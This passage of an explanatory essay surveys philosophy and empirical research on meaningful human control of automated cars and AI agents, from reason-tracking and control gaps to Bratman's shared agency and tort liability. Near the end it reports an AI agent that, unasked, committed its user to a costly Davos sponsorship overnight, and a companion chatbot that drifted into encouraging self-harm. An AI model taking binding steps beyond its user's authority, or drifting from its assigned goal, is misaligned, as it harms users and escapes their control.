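The reply explains what she has to answer for. If the agent keeps turning students away, the complaint should go to her, not to the technician who installed it. The reply explains less well why she controls the agent. The leader of the next research group has the same role and the same duty of confidentiality, so an agent that protects the institution's manuscripts serves both women's reasons. We would still say that only the first leader controls it, because she deployed it and wrote its instructions. Her role determines which reasons apply to her, but it doesn't link her to this particular machine.

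### A well-behaved car that nobody asked for

Kozlovski tested the demand that machines follow only good reasons with the case of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to drive him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons clearly count against the trip, but it is much less clear that the car should refuse. Yet it seems sensible for a car to refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. An account of tracking has to explain why the two cases differ.

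The addict may not be in control of himself, so an ordinary trip is a better test. Suppose the woman who has decided to go to the coast also has a sick aunt inland, and has better reasons to visit her aunt. Her car detects both her decision and these reasons, and takes her to the aunt's house. The car has followed the better reasons, and a good friend might have urged the same trip. But she was not in control of the car, because her decision made no difference to where it went. By Shepherd's measure, she had zero control over reaching the coast. If the car judged reasons perfectly, her decisions would matter only when they happened to be right.

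Veluwenkamp has a good reply available, which is that a competent adult's decision about how to spend her Saturday is itself a normative reason for other people not to redirect her. This doesn't revive the bootstrapping problem, because her decision to go to the coast gives everyone else, including the car's designers, a reason to leave the choice to her without giving her a new reason to prefer the coast. This reason applies to her own Saturday but not to the neighbour's flowers, and the child's college fund is somewhere in between.

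With this addition, a machine that tracks normative reasons will usually do what its user plans. To do so, it must detect her plan and respond when the plan changes, which is much of what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio asked for. A machine that ignored plans would miss some of the most important reasons, even if plans are not themselves reasons.

Designers could also decide in advance which moral questions the car deals with. Kozlovski describes a 2022 proposal for a "moral operational design domain", which might bar a car from driving onto lawns except in an emergency, and from assessing its passenger's choice of destination. This gives acceptable results in both the flower bed and casino cases, but only because someone has already judged them and written the answers into the rules.

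### When good reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski's main argument is that good reasons often don't determine what a machine should do, even once it has identified them. Everyone else in this dispute has assumed that they do. Following Raz, Kozlovski holds that people usually have several options that reason permits but does not require. In choices like the one between law and music, neither option is better, the two are not exactly equal, and more information may not help.

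People can often compare things they can't measure. Justice has no unit of measurement, yet an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas. Kozlovski is concerned with a different problem, in which people compare the options as carefully as they can and still find that none is best.

Suppose some soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Commanders have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions, and an officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could build a program that gave each consideration a number and calculated the best response. Kozlovski considers this absurd because the numbers would be more precise than the reasons they represent.

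A rule to follow only normative reasons doesn't help here, because those reasons leave the choice open. Limiting in advance what a machine considers doesn't help either, because the choice can remain open within those limits. Kozlovski also criticises the proximity scale, reading it as a proposal to give every reason a numerical "proximity value". This is not quite fair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules require only that reasons be ranked. But a ranking isn't enough if a passenger has two plans that are equally distant from the car's behaviour and require different roads.

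The problem also affects tracing. Kozlovski discusses an example from a 2022 article by Kevin Baum and others, in which an accredited program recommends that Herbert, a personnel executive, reject an applicant named April. The recommendation reflects a hidden bias against Black women, which Herbert has no reason to suspect. Since he can't see why the program made this recommendation, we can't fairly blame him for the discrimination, he can't justify the decision, and it doesn't express his values. An obvious remedy is to make such programs include reasons with their recommendations.

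Kozlovski argues that stated reasons may still leave a decision unexplained. If a meal-planning program gives creaminess as its reason for choosing a banana, the user learns what is good about a banana but not why she should prefer one to a sweet pear. This gap would matter far more to a doctor whose program recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. If the program cites A's age, B's family can point to facts in B's favour. The doctor may be able to show that choosing A was not wrong, which may be enough to protect her from blame, but she still can't explain why A got the organ *rather than* B. Kozlovski also worries that people who see several reasonable options will stop questioning what the program recommends.

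One suggestion is that programs make no recommendation in such cases, but they will be of little use if the cases are common. Another is to pick a more precise version of the standard of comparison, even though the choice is arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a person can create new reasons for one of the options by *committing* herself to it. Kozlovski leaves open whether any of this would work for machines.

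### Letting a plan settle it

Bratman's theory suggests another remedy, which Kozlovski does not consider. Plans let people settle on one of several options when their reasons favour none. A machine could therefore use good reasons to rule out unacceptable options, and then follow its user's plan among those that remain. Unlike Chang's proposal, this does not require a decision to create reasons, because the car can follow the road the driver has settled on even if the decision did not make that road better.

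The same idea helps determine whose control a machine is under. Suppose two women have identical cars and identical reasons, and the inland road and the coast road are equally acceptable to both. One has settled on the inland road and the other on the coast road, and each car goes where its driver planned. Since the women's reasons are the same, only their plans can explain why the cars take different roads. So even if every good reason belonged equally to everybody, a machine's behaviour could still depend on one person's decisions wherever the reasons left a choice open.

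Plans also keep a series of choices consistent. A hiring program that decided each close case separately might favor experience on Monday and potential on Tuesday. Each choice would be defensible, but applicants could reasonably complain about the inconsistency. An employer could prevent this with a general policy of favoring experience in close cases.

The remedy has limits because plans are partial, so a car will meet choices that its driver's plan does not cover. The car can ask her or, in small matters, pick an option itself, but if it picks, her decision doesn't explain what it does. The officer facing a mutiny may have no plan until he has made up his mind, and a program could at most show him which responses are acceptable.

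Choices that affect other people need a justification beyond the fact that someone planned them. A woman may choose her own road to the coast without justifying it, but a hospital can't just tell B's family that the doctor had planned to choose A. If the hospital had a published policy of favouring whoever had waited longer, the doctor could truthfully say why A came first. The family could accept this answer only if they thought the policy was fair, and a policy isn't fair just because it is somebody's plan.

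### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, proposed that we stop looking for responsibility gaps. They argued that nobody is to blame for some of the harm autonomous machines cause, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the machine's behaviour possible.

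In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the notion of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. Assigning the blame must therefore be possible, which contradicts the definition.

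The argument depends on what "fitting" means. Somebody might think a death calls for blame, in the sense that a person *ought* to have been answerable for it, without thinking there is a reason to do the impossible. The argument also concerns only blame. Santoni de Sio distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If an official can't explain a program's decision to the public, there is a gap in public accountability even if nobody deserves blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* also criticises attempts to dismiss the problem as a false one.

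Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also make a positive proposal that doesn't depend on the charge of incoherence. An agent has a *control gap* when its power over what it does is less than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. They measure the gap by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he hits nobody, because he exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her has no control gap. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, since we might forgive a human weakness that engineers could have kept out of a machine.

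The Tesla in the Florida crash arguably had a control gap whenever its driver used Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic, long before it met the lorry. The people who build and regulate such machines have a duty to close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do so:

- making the machine a moral agent that can respond to moral reasons itself;
- giving its operators meaningful human control;
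- adding safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage;
- restricting the circumstances in which it operates.

This directs attention to risks that people can still reduce instead of to blame after the harm, which is why Baum and colleagues adopt it. But it changes the subject slightly, because meaningful human control becomes one of several ways to make machines safe enough, and a machine can be safe enough without following anyone in particular. The car that takes the woman to her aunt's house may put nobody at unacceptable risk. If so, it has no control gap, although its passenger has no control over where it goes.

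### Gaining control by handing it over

Di Nucci, who defended Bratman's video games against their critics, has also argued that people can gain control by delegating. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, distinguished *having* control from the activity of *controlling*. A security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while thieves break in from underneath is controlling but does not have control. In an office where the corridor lights switch on and off automatically, the staff no longer do any controlling, yet they may have more control over their use of energy because they no longer waste it through laziness or forgetfulness.

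Delegation has this effect only if people keep overall control of the system they delegate to. The department's members are in control if they chose the lights at a meeting and could reverse the decision at another, but not if university administrators imposed the lights and the department has no say, even if the members like them. This condition also gives the right result for the woman at her aunt's house, who might be glad she went.

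More dangerous machines need more direct means of control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio thought that a political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones might be responsible for them but would no longer control them if they had no shut-down button. They also preferred direct, conscious control where an automatic routine might conflict with a person's wider goals, or where an outsider might take over the routine.

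Di Nucci stated the idea more strongly in a 2021 book, quoted in *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023): "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He calls this a paradox and explains it by saying that software controls things better than people do.

Little paradox remains if we ask what each person controls. Suppose automation raises the woman's chance of reaching the coast by noon from 90 Saturdays in 100 to 97. She has given up steering and gained control over when she arrives, and she keeps that control as long as the car will still turn back when she changes her mind. Often, though, one person gives up control and others gain it, as when John's car enforces the duty to help.

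## 2019 to 2026: testing whether automated cars respond to human reasons

The figures of 90 and 97 Saturdays are invented. To get real ones, an engineer would first have to decide what to count, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave no way to measure either the tracking or the tracing condition.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have since done much of this work. Daniël Heikoop and colleagues proposed a quantitative framework for automated driving in 2019. In 2020 Simeon Calvert and Giulio Mecacci classified the forms of tracking and tracing and treated tracking as a sum over individual reasons. Calvert and others also devised a tracing score based on how far each person involved with a car can exert control.

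In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) then drew nine principles from work on weapons, cars and medicine, and used them to build a method for diagramming any autonomous system. The designer puts the machine, its user and anyone who can take over remotely in the middle. The next layer contains the manufacturers, the people who train users and the machine's surroundings, and the outer layer contains regulators and society. For each group, the designer asks what control it has, whether its members know enough to use that control, and how it could improve. People and machines near the centre improve through experience, while those further out make deliberate changes, such as new software or a training course.

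Experience doesn't always increase control, though. A driver who learns that a touch on the wheel silences Autopilot's warnings may watch the road less.

The diagram can show a manufacturer that nobody has trained the users. It does not measure reasons or behaviour, and Calvert excluded the technical side of tracking from the paper.

### Asking experts about a cyclist

Testing whether a car responds to the relevant reasons requires first identifying those reasons. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) approached 35 specialists in automated driving and interviewed 18. Twelve of the 18 worked at universities and six in industry, and their fields ranged from motion planning to ethics and law.

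The interviewers first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects mattered. They then showed a video of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but the car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines to use it. The interviewers asked what everyone on the road would do next, and why.

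The researchers identified 13 kinds of reason in the answers to the opening questions, including safety, traffic law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, emissions and local custom. The experts generally put safety first, but they disagreed about what it required. Some thought the car would stay behind the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre. Others thought staying behind would disrupt the traffic and so create other risks. The interviewers had asked only what the car would do about the cyclist, but some experts also said what it *should* do. At least six favoured overtaking, and only one, the specialist in law, favoured staying behind.

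These answers count against any fixed ranking of reasons. The two-rule algorithm of 2019 would rank a law against overtaking above a passenger's wish to overtake, but most of the experts who gave an opinion would have let practical considerations override the law on an empty road.

The study's results fit the proximity scale partly because the researchers had used the scale to sort the answers. Moral reasons tended to belong to distant people, such as legislators, and tactical reasons to people nearby, but one of the sorting criteria was the role of the person whose reason it was.

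Suryana and colleagues measured stated reasons and some they inferred from the context. They wanted normative reasons, in Veluwenkamp's sense, but asking what people *will* do also brings out motivating ones. For example, an expert can predict that the driver will take over because he is late without saying that being late is a good reason to cross the line.

### Scoring the paths a car could take

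In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) quantified a version of the cyclist case. They assigned one reason to each of three people: a policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants plenty of room and doesn't want a car close behind for long.

For each path the car could take, a formula gives every person's reason a value between 0 and 1 at each moment. The driver's value, for instance, stays at 1 until the car has followed the cyclist for a set time and then decays. Five seconds past the limit it is about 0.37. The average over the whole path is that person's fit, F. The score of a path T is then

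S(T) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

where the weights w add up to 1 and express how much each person counts. (If a person has several reasons, F is a weighted average of them.) B is a balance term, meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. For three people who should ideally count equally,

B = (1 − d/0.577) × m

- d is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and one third.
- 0.577 is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights.
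- m is the smallest weight divided by one third.

With equal weights, B is 1. If anyone's weight is zero, m is zero and so is every score. Suppose the driver gets 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. Then d is 0.189, m is 0.6 and B is 0.40. (Suryana and colleagues give 0.487 for these weights, which is the result without the division by 0.577.)

The table applies the formula to three paths with invented values for F.

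| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Score, equal weights | Score, driver 0.6 | Score, cyclist 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Pass with a wide gap | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In the researchers' own simulation, the cyclist rode at 5 kilometres per hour on an otherwise empty road with a limit of 30. They compared staying behind the cyclist with passing at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight for the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight for the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes abruptly switched which option scored highest.

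It is uncomfortable that a method designed to protect everyone's reasons favours the closest pass. The balance term can't prevent this because it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and never changes their order. The term discourages designers from giving the cyclist no weight, but a car can still choose a path that suits her badly if the others gain enough. In the invented example, the designers could avoid this by rejecting any path with a fit below 0.4 for anyone, which would leave only the wide pass.

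The study measured how well a simulated path matched formulas that stand for people's reasons. No driver or cyclist judged the paths. Suryana and colleagues acknowledged that they had no method for choosing the weights, and that a police officer may regard crossing the line as simply legal or illegal, not as a matter of degree. A high score for one path also does not show that a car tracks people's reasons. To test that, engineers would have to change a person's reasons and see whether the car chose another path.

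### Stating the reasons to a model

In February 2026, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues reported an experiment of roughly this kind in *CARE-Drive*. They gave the cyclist problem to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (the full model, mini and nano) and left out newer models because of cost and limited access.

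Each model received a picture of the road and a description of the situation, and had to recommend overtaking or staying behind. In some runs, the instructions also included the 13 kinds of reason from the interviews. The researchers ran each condition 30 times.

No model recommended overtaking unless it was given the reasons. With them, the full model recommended it in 20 of 30 runs when it had to answer directly, and in all 30 when it was told to reason step by step or to compare the two options first. The mini model recommended overtaking in at most 28 runs, and the nano model in at most 11.

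Adding the reasons clearly changed the recommendations. But the researchers also told the models to give absolute priority to avoiding physical harm and to weigh the other reasons, including legality, against one another. A model that had treated the traffic law as binding may simply have followed an instruction to stop doing so. And since the researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, the experiment can't show which of them changed the recommendations.

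They then kept the reasons fixed and varied the facts. They used the full model with instructions to compare the options, partly because it had agreed most often with the experts who favoured overtaking. Every case now included an oncoming car. They ran each of 120 combinations of conditions 30 times and fitted a statistical model to the 3,600 recommendations. In the starting case, the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody was waiting behind, there was no hurry, the automated car had spent 12 seconds behind the cyclist, and there was no limit on the explanation.

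| Change from the starting case | Odds of overtaking multiplied by | Predicted chance of overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds from a collision | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A vehicle waiting behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| A passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| An explanation of only a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The distance of the oncoming car had a large effect in the sensible direction, while time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect. The effect of a vehicle behind is less certain, because in an earlier trial on an empty road, adding one reduced recommendations to overtake from 23 out of 30 to 12 out of 30.

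Suryana and colleagues expected a passenger's hurry to make overtaking more likely, as time pressure does with human drivers, but it made overtaking less likely. If tracking means responding to good reasons, this isn't obviously a failure, because being late is a weak reason to cross a double line in front of an oncoming car.

The last row is more worrying, because the permitted length of an explanation is not a reason for or against overtaking. According to the fitted model, with 8.5 seconds to spare and a vehicle behind, limiting the length cuts the chance of overtaking from about 92 per cent to 14 per cent. Removing the limit isn't practical, because in the scene with the oncoming car, an answer with no length limit took nearly 20 seconds, and the car would have passed by then.

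This experiment varied the stated reasons and the facts that bear on them, and measured the models' recommendations. That is closer to the tracking condition than a score for a single path. The researchers accepted that the experiment can't show whether the models weighed the reasons in reaching their recommendations.

### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

People who share the steering with a computer can also report how much control they feel they have. In May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues compared such reports with what drivers did in a simulator, in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community in Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a car at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road.

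The computer helped in one of two ways. In *haptic shared control*, the computer and the driver apply force to the wheel at the same time. In *traded control*, the computer steers until the driver pushes hard enough, then gives up the wheel until she has stopped pushing for more than a second. Each participant drove four trials in each mode. In every trial, the computer at some point steered toward a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not stepped in. After each trial, the participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10, including whether they had had sufficient control, whether the car had understood their intentions, and how responsible they had felt.

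With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. They also rated their control and their cooperation with the car higher, though the researchers treated these rating differences as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes.

The ratings matched the drivers' behaviour poorly. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed only one. The more the driver and the computer pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (p = 0.001). Another link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, with drivers feeling more in control in trials where they had reacted more slowly (p = 0.014). If none of the links were real, 15 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 slightly more than half the time. Only the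 first finding would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The second finding would matter if it were confirmed. The researchers suggested that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control. A driver who narrowly missed the motorcyclist could then feel more in control than one who avoided him in good time. Another possible explanation is that confident drivers become complacent, but shared control produced both the higher ratings and the faster reactions.

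The car also had no way of understanding a driver. Its computer followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. A driver who happened to want the same path would meet little resistance and might feel understood. The study measured feelings of control, outcomes such as the time to a collision, and the forces on the wheel, which roughly indicated what drivers intended at that moment. A car could do well on all of these measures without tracking anyone's reasons.

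### The sense of agency

In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, supervised by Mecacci, Tiebosch (2024) gave such feelings a larger role. Tiebosch argued that psychological research on the *sense of agency*, a person's experience of controlling her own actions and their effects, supports the tracking condition and the proximity scale. Psychologists measure this sense by asking people about it, or indirectly, for example by having them judge the delay between an action and its effect. The more agency people feel, the shorter they judge the delay to be.

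Tiebosch's main evidence is that people can feel more in control when a machine does some of the work. Wen and colleagues (2015) asked participants to move a dot across a screen by pressing keys. When a computer helped by ignoring many of their commands, participants performed better and generally felt more agency. Inoue and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect even when participants knew about the help. Tiebosch concluded that agreement between results and intentions matters more than direct operation. Vinding and colleagues (2013) had also found that distal intentions affected the sense of agency more than proximal ones did, which Tiebosch took as support for letting a more distal reason override a proximal one.

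Other experiments suggest the opposite. Berberian and colleagues (2012) had participants resolve conflicts between aircraft routes, and their sense of agency fell as the computer took over more of the work. Tiebosch thought these results could be reconciled with the earlier ones. The first task the computer took over in that experiment was choosing the new heading, which left participants with no heading of their own for the result to match. Tanimoto and colleagues (2017) found that operators of construction machinery felt less agency when automation pursued the goal for them than when it helped them follow a path. Tiebosch suggested that the operators may have had in mind a different, equally good way of reaching the goal.

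These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test, because any rise in agency can be explained as the machine matching people's intentions and any fall as a mismatch. To avoid this, researchers would need to record what participants intend before the machine acts. They would also have to separate intentions from success, because participants in the dot experiment wanted to do well and the help made them do better.

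Feelings of agency can also be mistaken. In a virtual-reality experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues (2021), participants felt more agency over an object when the display halved their visible errors, although it no longer showed where their hands really were. The research therefore supports the limited claim that people can feel in control of something they are not operating. This helps to answer the complaint that tracking has nothing to do with control as people experience it, but a feeling of control can't show whether the machine meets the tracking condition.

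### Changing only the plan

None of these studies tests whether a machine responds to a plan that a person holds over time. The path scores and the models' recommendations each concern a single manoeuvre. A simulator trial lasted less than two minutes, and the experimenters had set the drivers' task. Vinding's result involves distal intentions, but it concerns people's sense of their own agency.

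The passenger's hurry in the vision-language experiment is the nearest thing to a plan, but it is a present state, and we can infer little from it about what she has arranged. If she plans to be at a meeting by nine and the car will get her there by ten to nine even if it stays behind the cyclist, staying there doesn't interfere with her plan.

A more direct test, based on Bratman's theory, would keep the road the same and change only the passenger's plan. Two passengers come up behind the same cyclist, where overtaking and staying behind are both acceptable. One has ten minutes to catch a train, and the other has an hour. A car that tracks plans should be readier to overtake for the first passenger. If the second snaps "get on with it" but still has her hour, the experimenters can see whether the car responds to her mood or her plan. If the first hears that her train is cancelled, the car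 should no longer overtake to save time.

The experimenters would have to record each passenger's plan before the trip, since otherwise they would be guessing at it from the behaviour they wanted to explain. They would also need longer trials, so that passengers had time to make a plan, arrange other things around it and come across a reason to change it.

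## 1992 to 2026: shared plans between a person and a machine

An AI agent that answers letters or arranges a trip has to work out many of the steps itself. To judge whether a person controls it, we have to compare what she planned with the steps the agent added. Bratman's 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity" set out a theory of how two people's plans fit together, and his 2014 book *Shared Agency* developed it. Others have since applied the theory to people who work with machines.

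### Painting a house together

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, describes two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger happens to walk beside them at the same speed. All three avoid bumping into one another, but only the friends have a *shared intention*. Unlike John Searle, Bratman did not think this requires a special kind of attitude. He thought it consists of ordinary intentions in two people's minds, with the right contents and the right connections between them.

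In a lecture, Bratman (2014) built up a shared intention from five parts, using the example of two people, Sue and Jake, who paint a house together.

1. Sue intends that *they* paint the house, and so does Jake. Neither intends only to do a share of the work.
2. Each intends that they do it partly because of the other's intention. This excludes somebody who intends that "we" go to San Francisco and means to throw the other person into the boot of a car.
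3. Each intends that they respond to each other as they go along, and that their subplans *mesh*, meaning that they could carry out all of them together.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Subplans are plans for how to carry out the shared activity. If Sue plans to paint the whole house green and Jake plans to paint it all purple, their subplans do not mesh. Subplans can mesh without being the same. Sue may want cheap paint and Jake may want paint from a particular shop, and both can have their way if the shop sells cheap paint. Nor do the subplans have to mesh at the start. Sue and Jake each intend them to mesh, which gives them a reason to settle the colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that Bratman requires this intention because Sue and Jake would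 not be cooperating if their subplans meshed by accident and neither would have changed theirs had they clashed.

They can have different reasons for painting. In Bratman's example, one painter can't stand the old colour and the other can't stand the mildew.

Bratman (2022) argued in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that Sue can intend that *they* paint the house even though Jake's part is not up to her. His argument relies on the fourth condition. If Jake will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, Sue can be fairly confident that they will paint the house if she goes on intending it. Each has some control over whether they paint it, although neither controls the other.

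*A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman 2003) lists the three marks of shared cooperative activity in Bratman's 1992 paper as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman softened the last of these to a willingness to help in at least some circumstances. The later theory needs no separate condition about help. If Sue intends that they paint the house and sees that Jake can't move the ladder alone, means-end coherence already puts pressure on her to help him. According to the course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, Bratman also added, after 1992, the condition about keeping the intention. He first presented his conditions as necessary, but from 1997 he claimed only that they are enough, since people might manage to act together in other ways.

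The 2014 conditions may still be too strict. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig described a case in which Sue and Jake agree to paint half the house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. Because of a slight misunderstanding, Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point, and the house gets finished. They have surely painted it together intentionally, although their subplans did not mesh completely. Ludwig concluded that the theory needs a margin for error, but found it hard to say how wide. Anyone who applies the theory to machines faces the same problem, because an agent that fills in a plan will nearly always depart somewhere from what its user had in mind.

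### The driver as supervisor

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017, in print 2018), Nyholm proposed that people and automated cars act together, with a person as the supervisor. Nyholm started from what machines can do and set aside which of their actions are intentional. A very simple agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, like a robot that roams a room and puts objects of a certain shape into a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may do so under an authority who can stop it or take over. An automated car does all this, but unlike a responsible adult, it cannot understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct.

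Nyholm compared the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But if a parent tells her to rake leaves and checks that she does it properly, Nyholm considered the raking something they do together, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves because other people choose its destination and rules. The comparison also suggests that the people who direct and supervise the car are responsible for what it does, just as we blame an adult who gets a child to rob a bank and supervises the robbery, even if the child holds the gun.

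A car may have more than one supervisor. After the Florida crash of 2016, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California that year, Google accepted some of the responsibility. Nyholm thought either answer could be right, depending on who supervises the car. In his view, the person in the car is responsible if they supervise it and would take over when necessary, while the engineers are responsible if they monitor it and keep updating it to suit their own judgement. Often the owner chooses where to go and the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm did not settle who is responsible in such cases, but suggested asking who can stop the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows, and who understands how it works.

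The first arrangement does not describe what happened in Florida, where the driver was in the role of a supervisor but hardly supervised. A parent who sets a child to work and falls asleep may well be responsible for the result. That responsibility would come from the parent's duty to watch, whether or not the two were acting together.

### Can a car share an intention?

The obvious objection to Nyholm, that a machine has no intentions to share, depends on what an intention is. Functionalists hold that a state is an intention if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, and on that view even a program that plays Go may have some. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) granted that a machine may have intentions and made a better objection. To act together in Bratman's sense, the car and its passenger must each intend that *they* drive home. But the car would do its job just as well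 if it intended only to drive to a certain address and the passenger intended only to use it to get there.

Köhler used Bratman's theory because the main alternatives are even less favourable to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, and a car can't take on obligations. Searle treats intentions about what "we" are doing as a basic biological phenomenon. Bratman's theory requires neither. He thinks, for example, that two admirers of Ayn Rand could sing a duet together even after each had announced that there were no obligations between them.

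Nyholm might reply that a supervisor and a subordinate act together differently from two equals. Bratman restricted his theory to groups in which nobody has authority over the rest, such as a string quartet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has suggested an extension in which the person in authority intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as subplans, and the subordinate intends to adopt them and to fit his other subplans around them. Köhler pointed out that this extension still begins with an activity both parties intend to do together, which the car and its passenger may lack.

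In Köhler's own view, people use these machines as *instruments*, much as they use police dogs. A trainer has to prepare a dog properly and warn the handler about risks, and the handler has to keep the dog from hurting bystanders. If something goes wrong, we ask who neglected a duty, without needing to suppose that the dog and the handler shared an intention.

This argument is persuasive for cars, and Köhler did not rule out a future machine that shares intentions. But duties of care are little help in finding where a long task went wrong. Unlike a police dog, an AI agent may choose whom to write to, what to offer and when to accept, which are decisions its user would otherwise have made in filling in the plan.

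### A checklist for lawyers

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses Bratman's theory to examine such decisions without claiming that machines share intentions. The paper is about American tort law, which determines who must pay for wrongfully caused harm. Yao lists five conditions for acting together, much like those for Sue and Jake, and says that current AI systems do not meet them because these systems do not form intentions about what "we" will do, have no commitments, and cannot take part in common knowledge.

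But AI agents behave like partners in many ways. They revise their work after feedback, break a goal into steps and stay on a task over many exchanges. Yao calls this a "functional illusion" of cooperation and warns that people who accept it check less. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) helps explain the illusion because it treats an agent's behaviour as people's main evidence of whether the agent is a cooperative partner.

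Yao therefore uses the conditions to diagnose failures. A court can ask which condition the user thought was met and at which step it failed. The rules about who pays come from existing law on people who act together or on one another's behalf. This approach avoids Köhler's objection because a user can rely on cooperation, and be harmed when it is missing, even if the machine was never capable of cooperating.

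Yao sorts interactions by who does the planning.

| Category | Who plans | Legal model | Who is likely to be liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | The agent changes its goals or course without checking with the user | An employee's "frolic", a substantial departure from the job | The developer, under strict product liability |
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Ordinary law on defective products and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
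| Joint planning, led by the person | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning, led by the AI | The AI recommends and the person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who ignored clear warnings, or the developer whose system hid its uncertainty |

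Under the control test, an employer who directs how work is done is liable for an employee's wrongs, while a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for a contractor's. Yao's example of drift, which draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually comes to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, although nobody has asked it to.

One incident can fall into several categories, so Yao classifies the harmful step. A court would ask whether the records contain a goal set by a person, whether a chain of stated subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent took a serious step, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, without confirmation. A step counts as joint planning if it serves the person's goal, even if she never authorised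 the step, and as drift if it serves a new goal.

The legal comparisons are less exact than Yao suggests. When a contractor, or an employee who strays from assigned work, causes harm, there is a person to sue. Software can't pay damages, so Yao assigns the liability to the developer, comparing the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools. That may be good policy, but Bratman's conditions don't support it. They can show that a step was never part of the user's plan, but not who should pay for the harm it caused.

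### A sponsorship at Davos

Yao's main example of joint planning led by a person comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity for him, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

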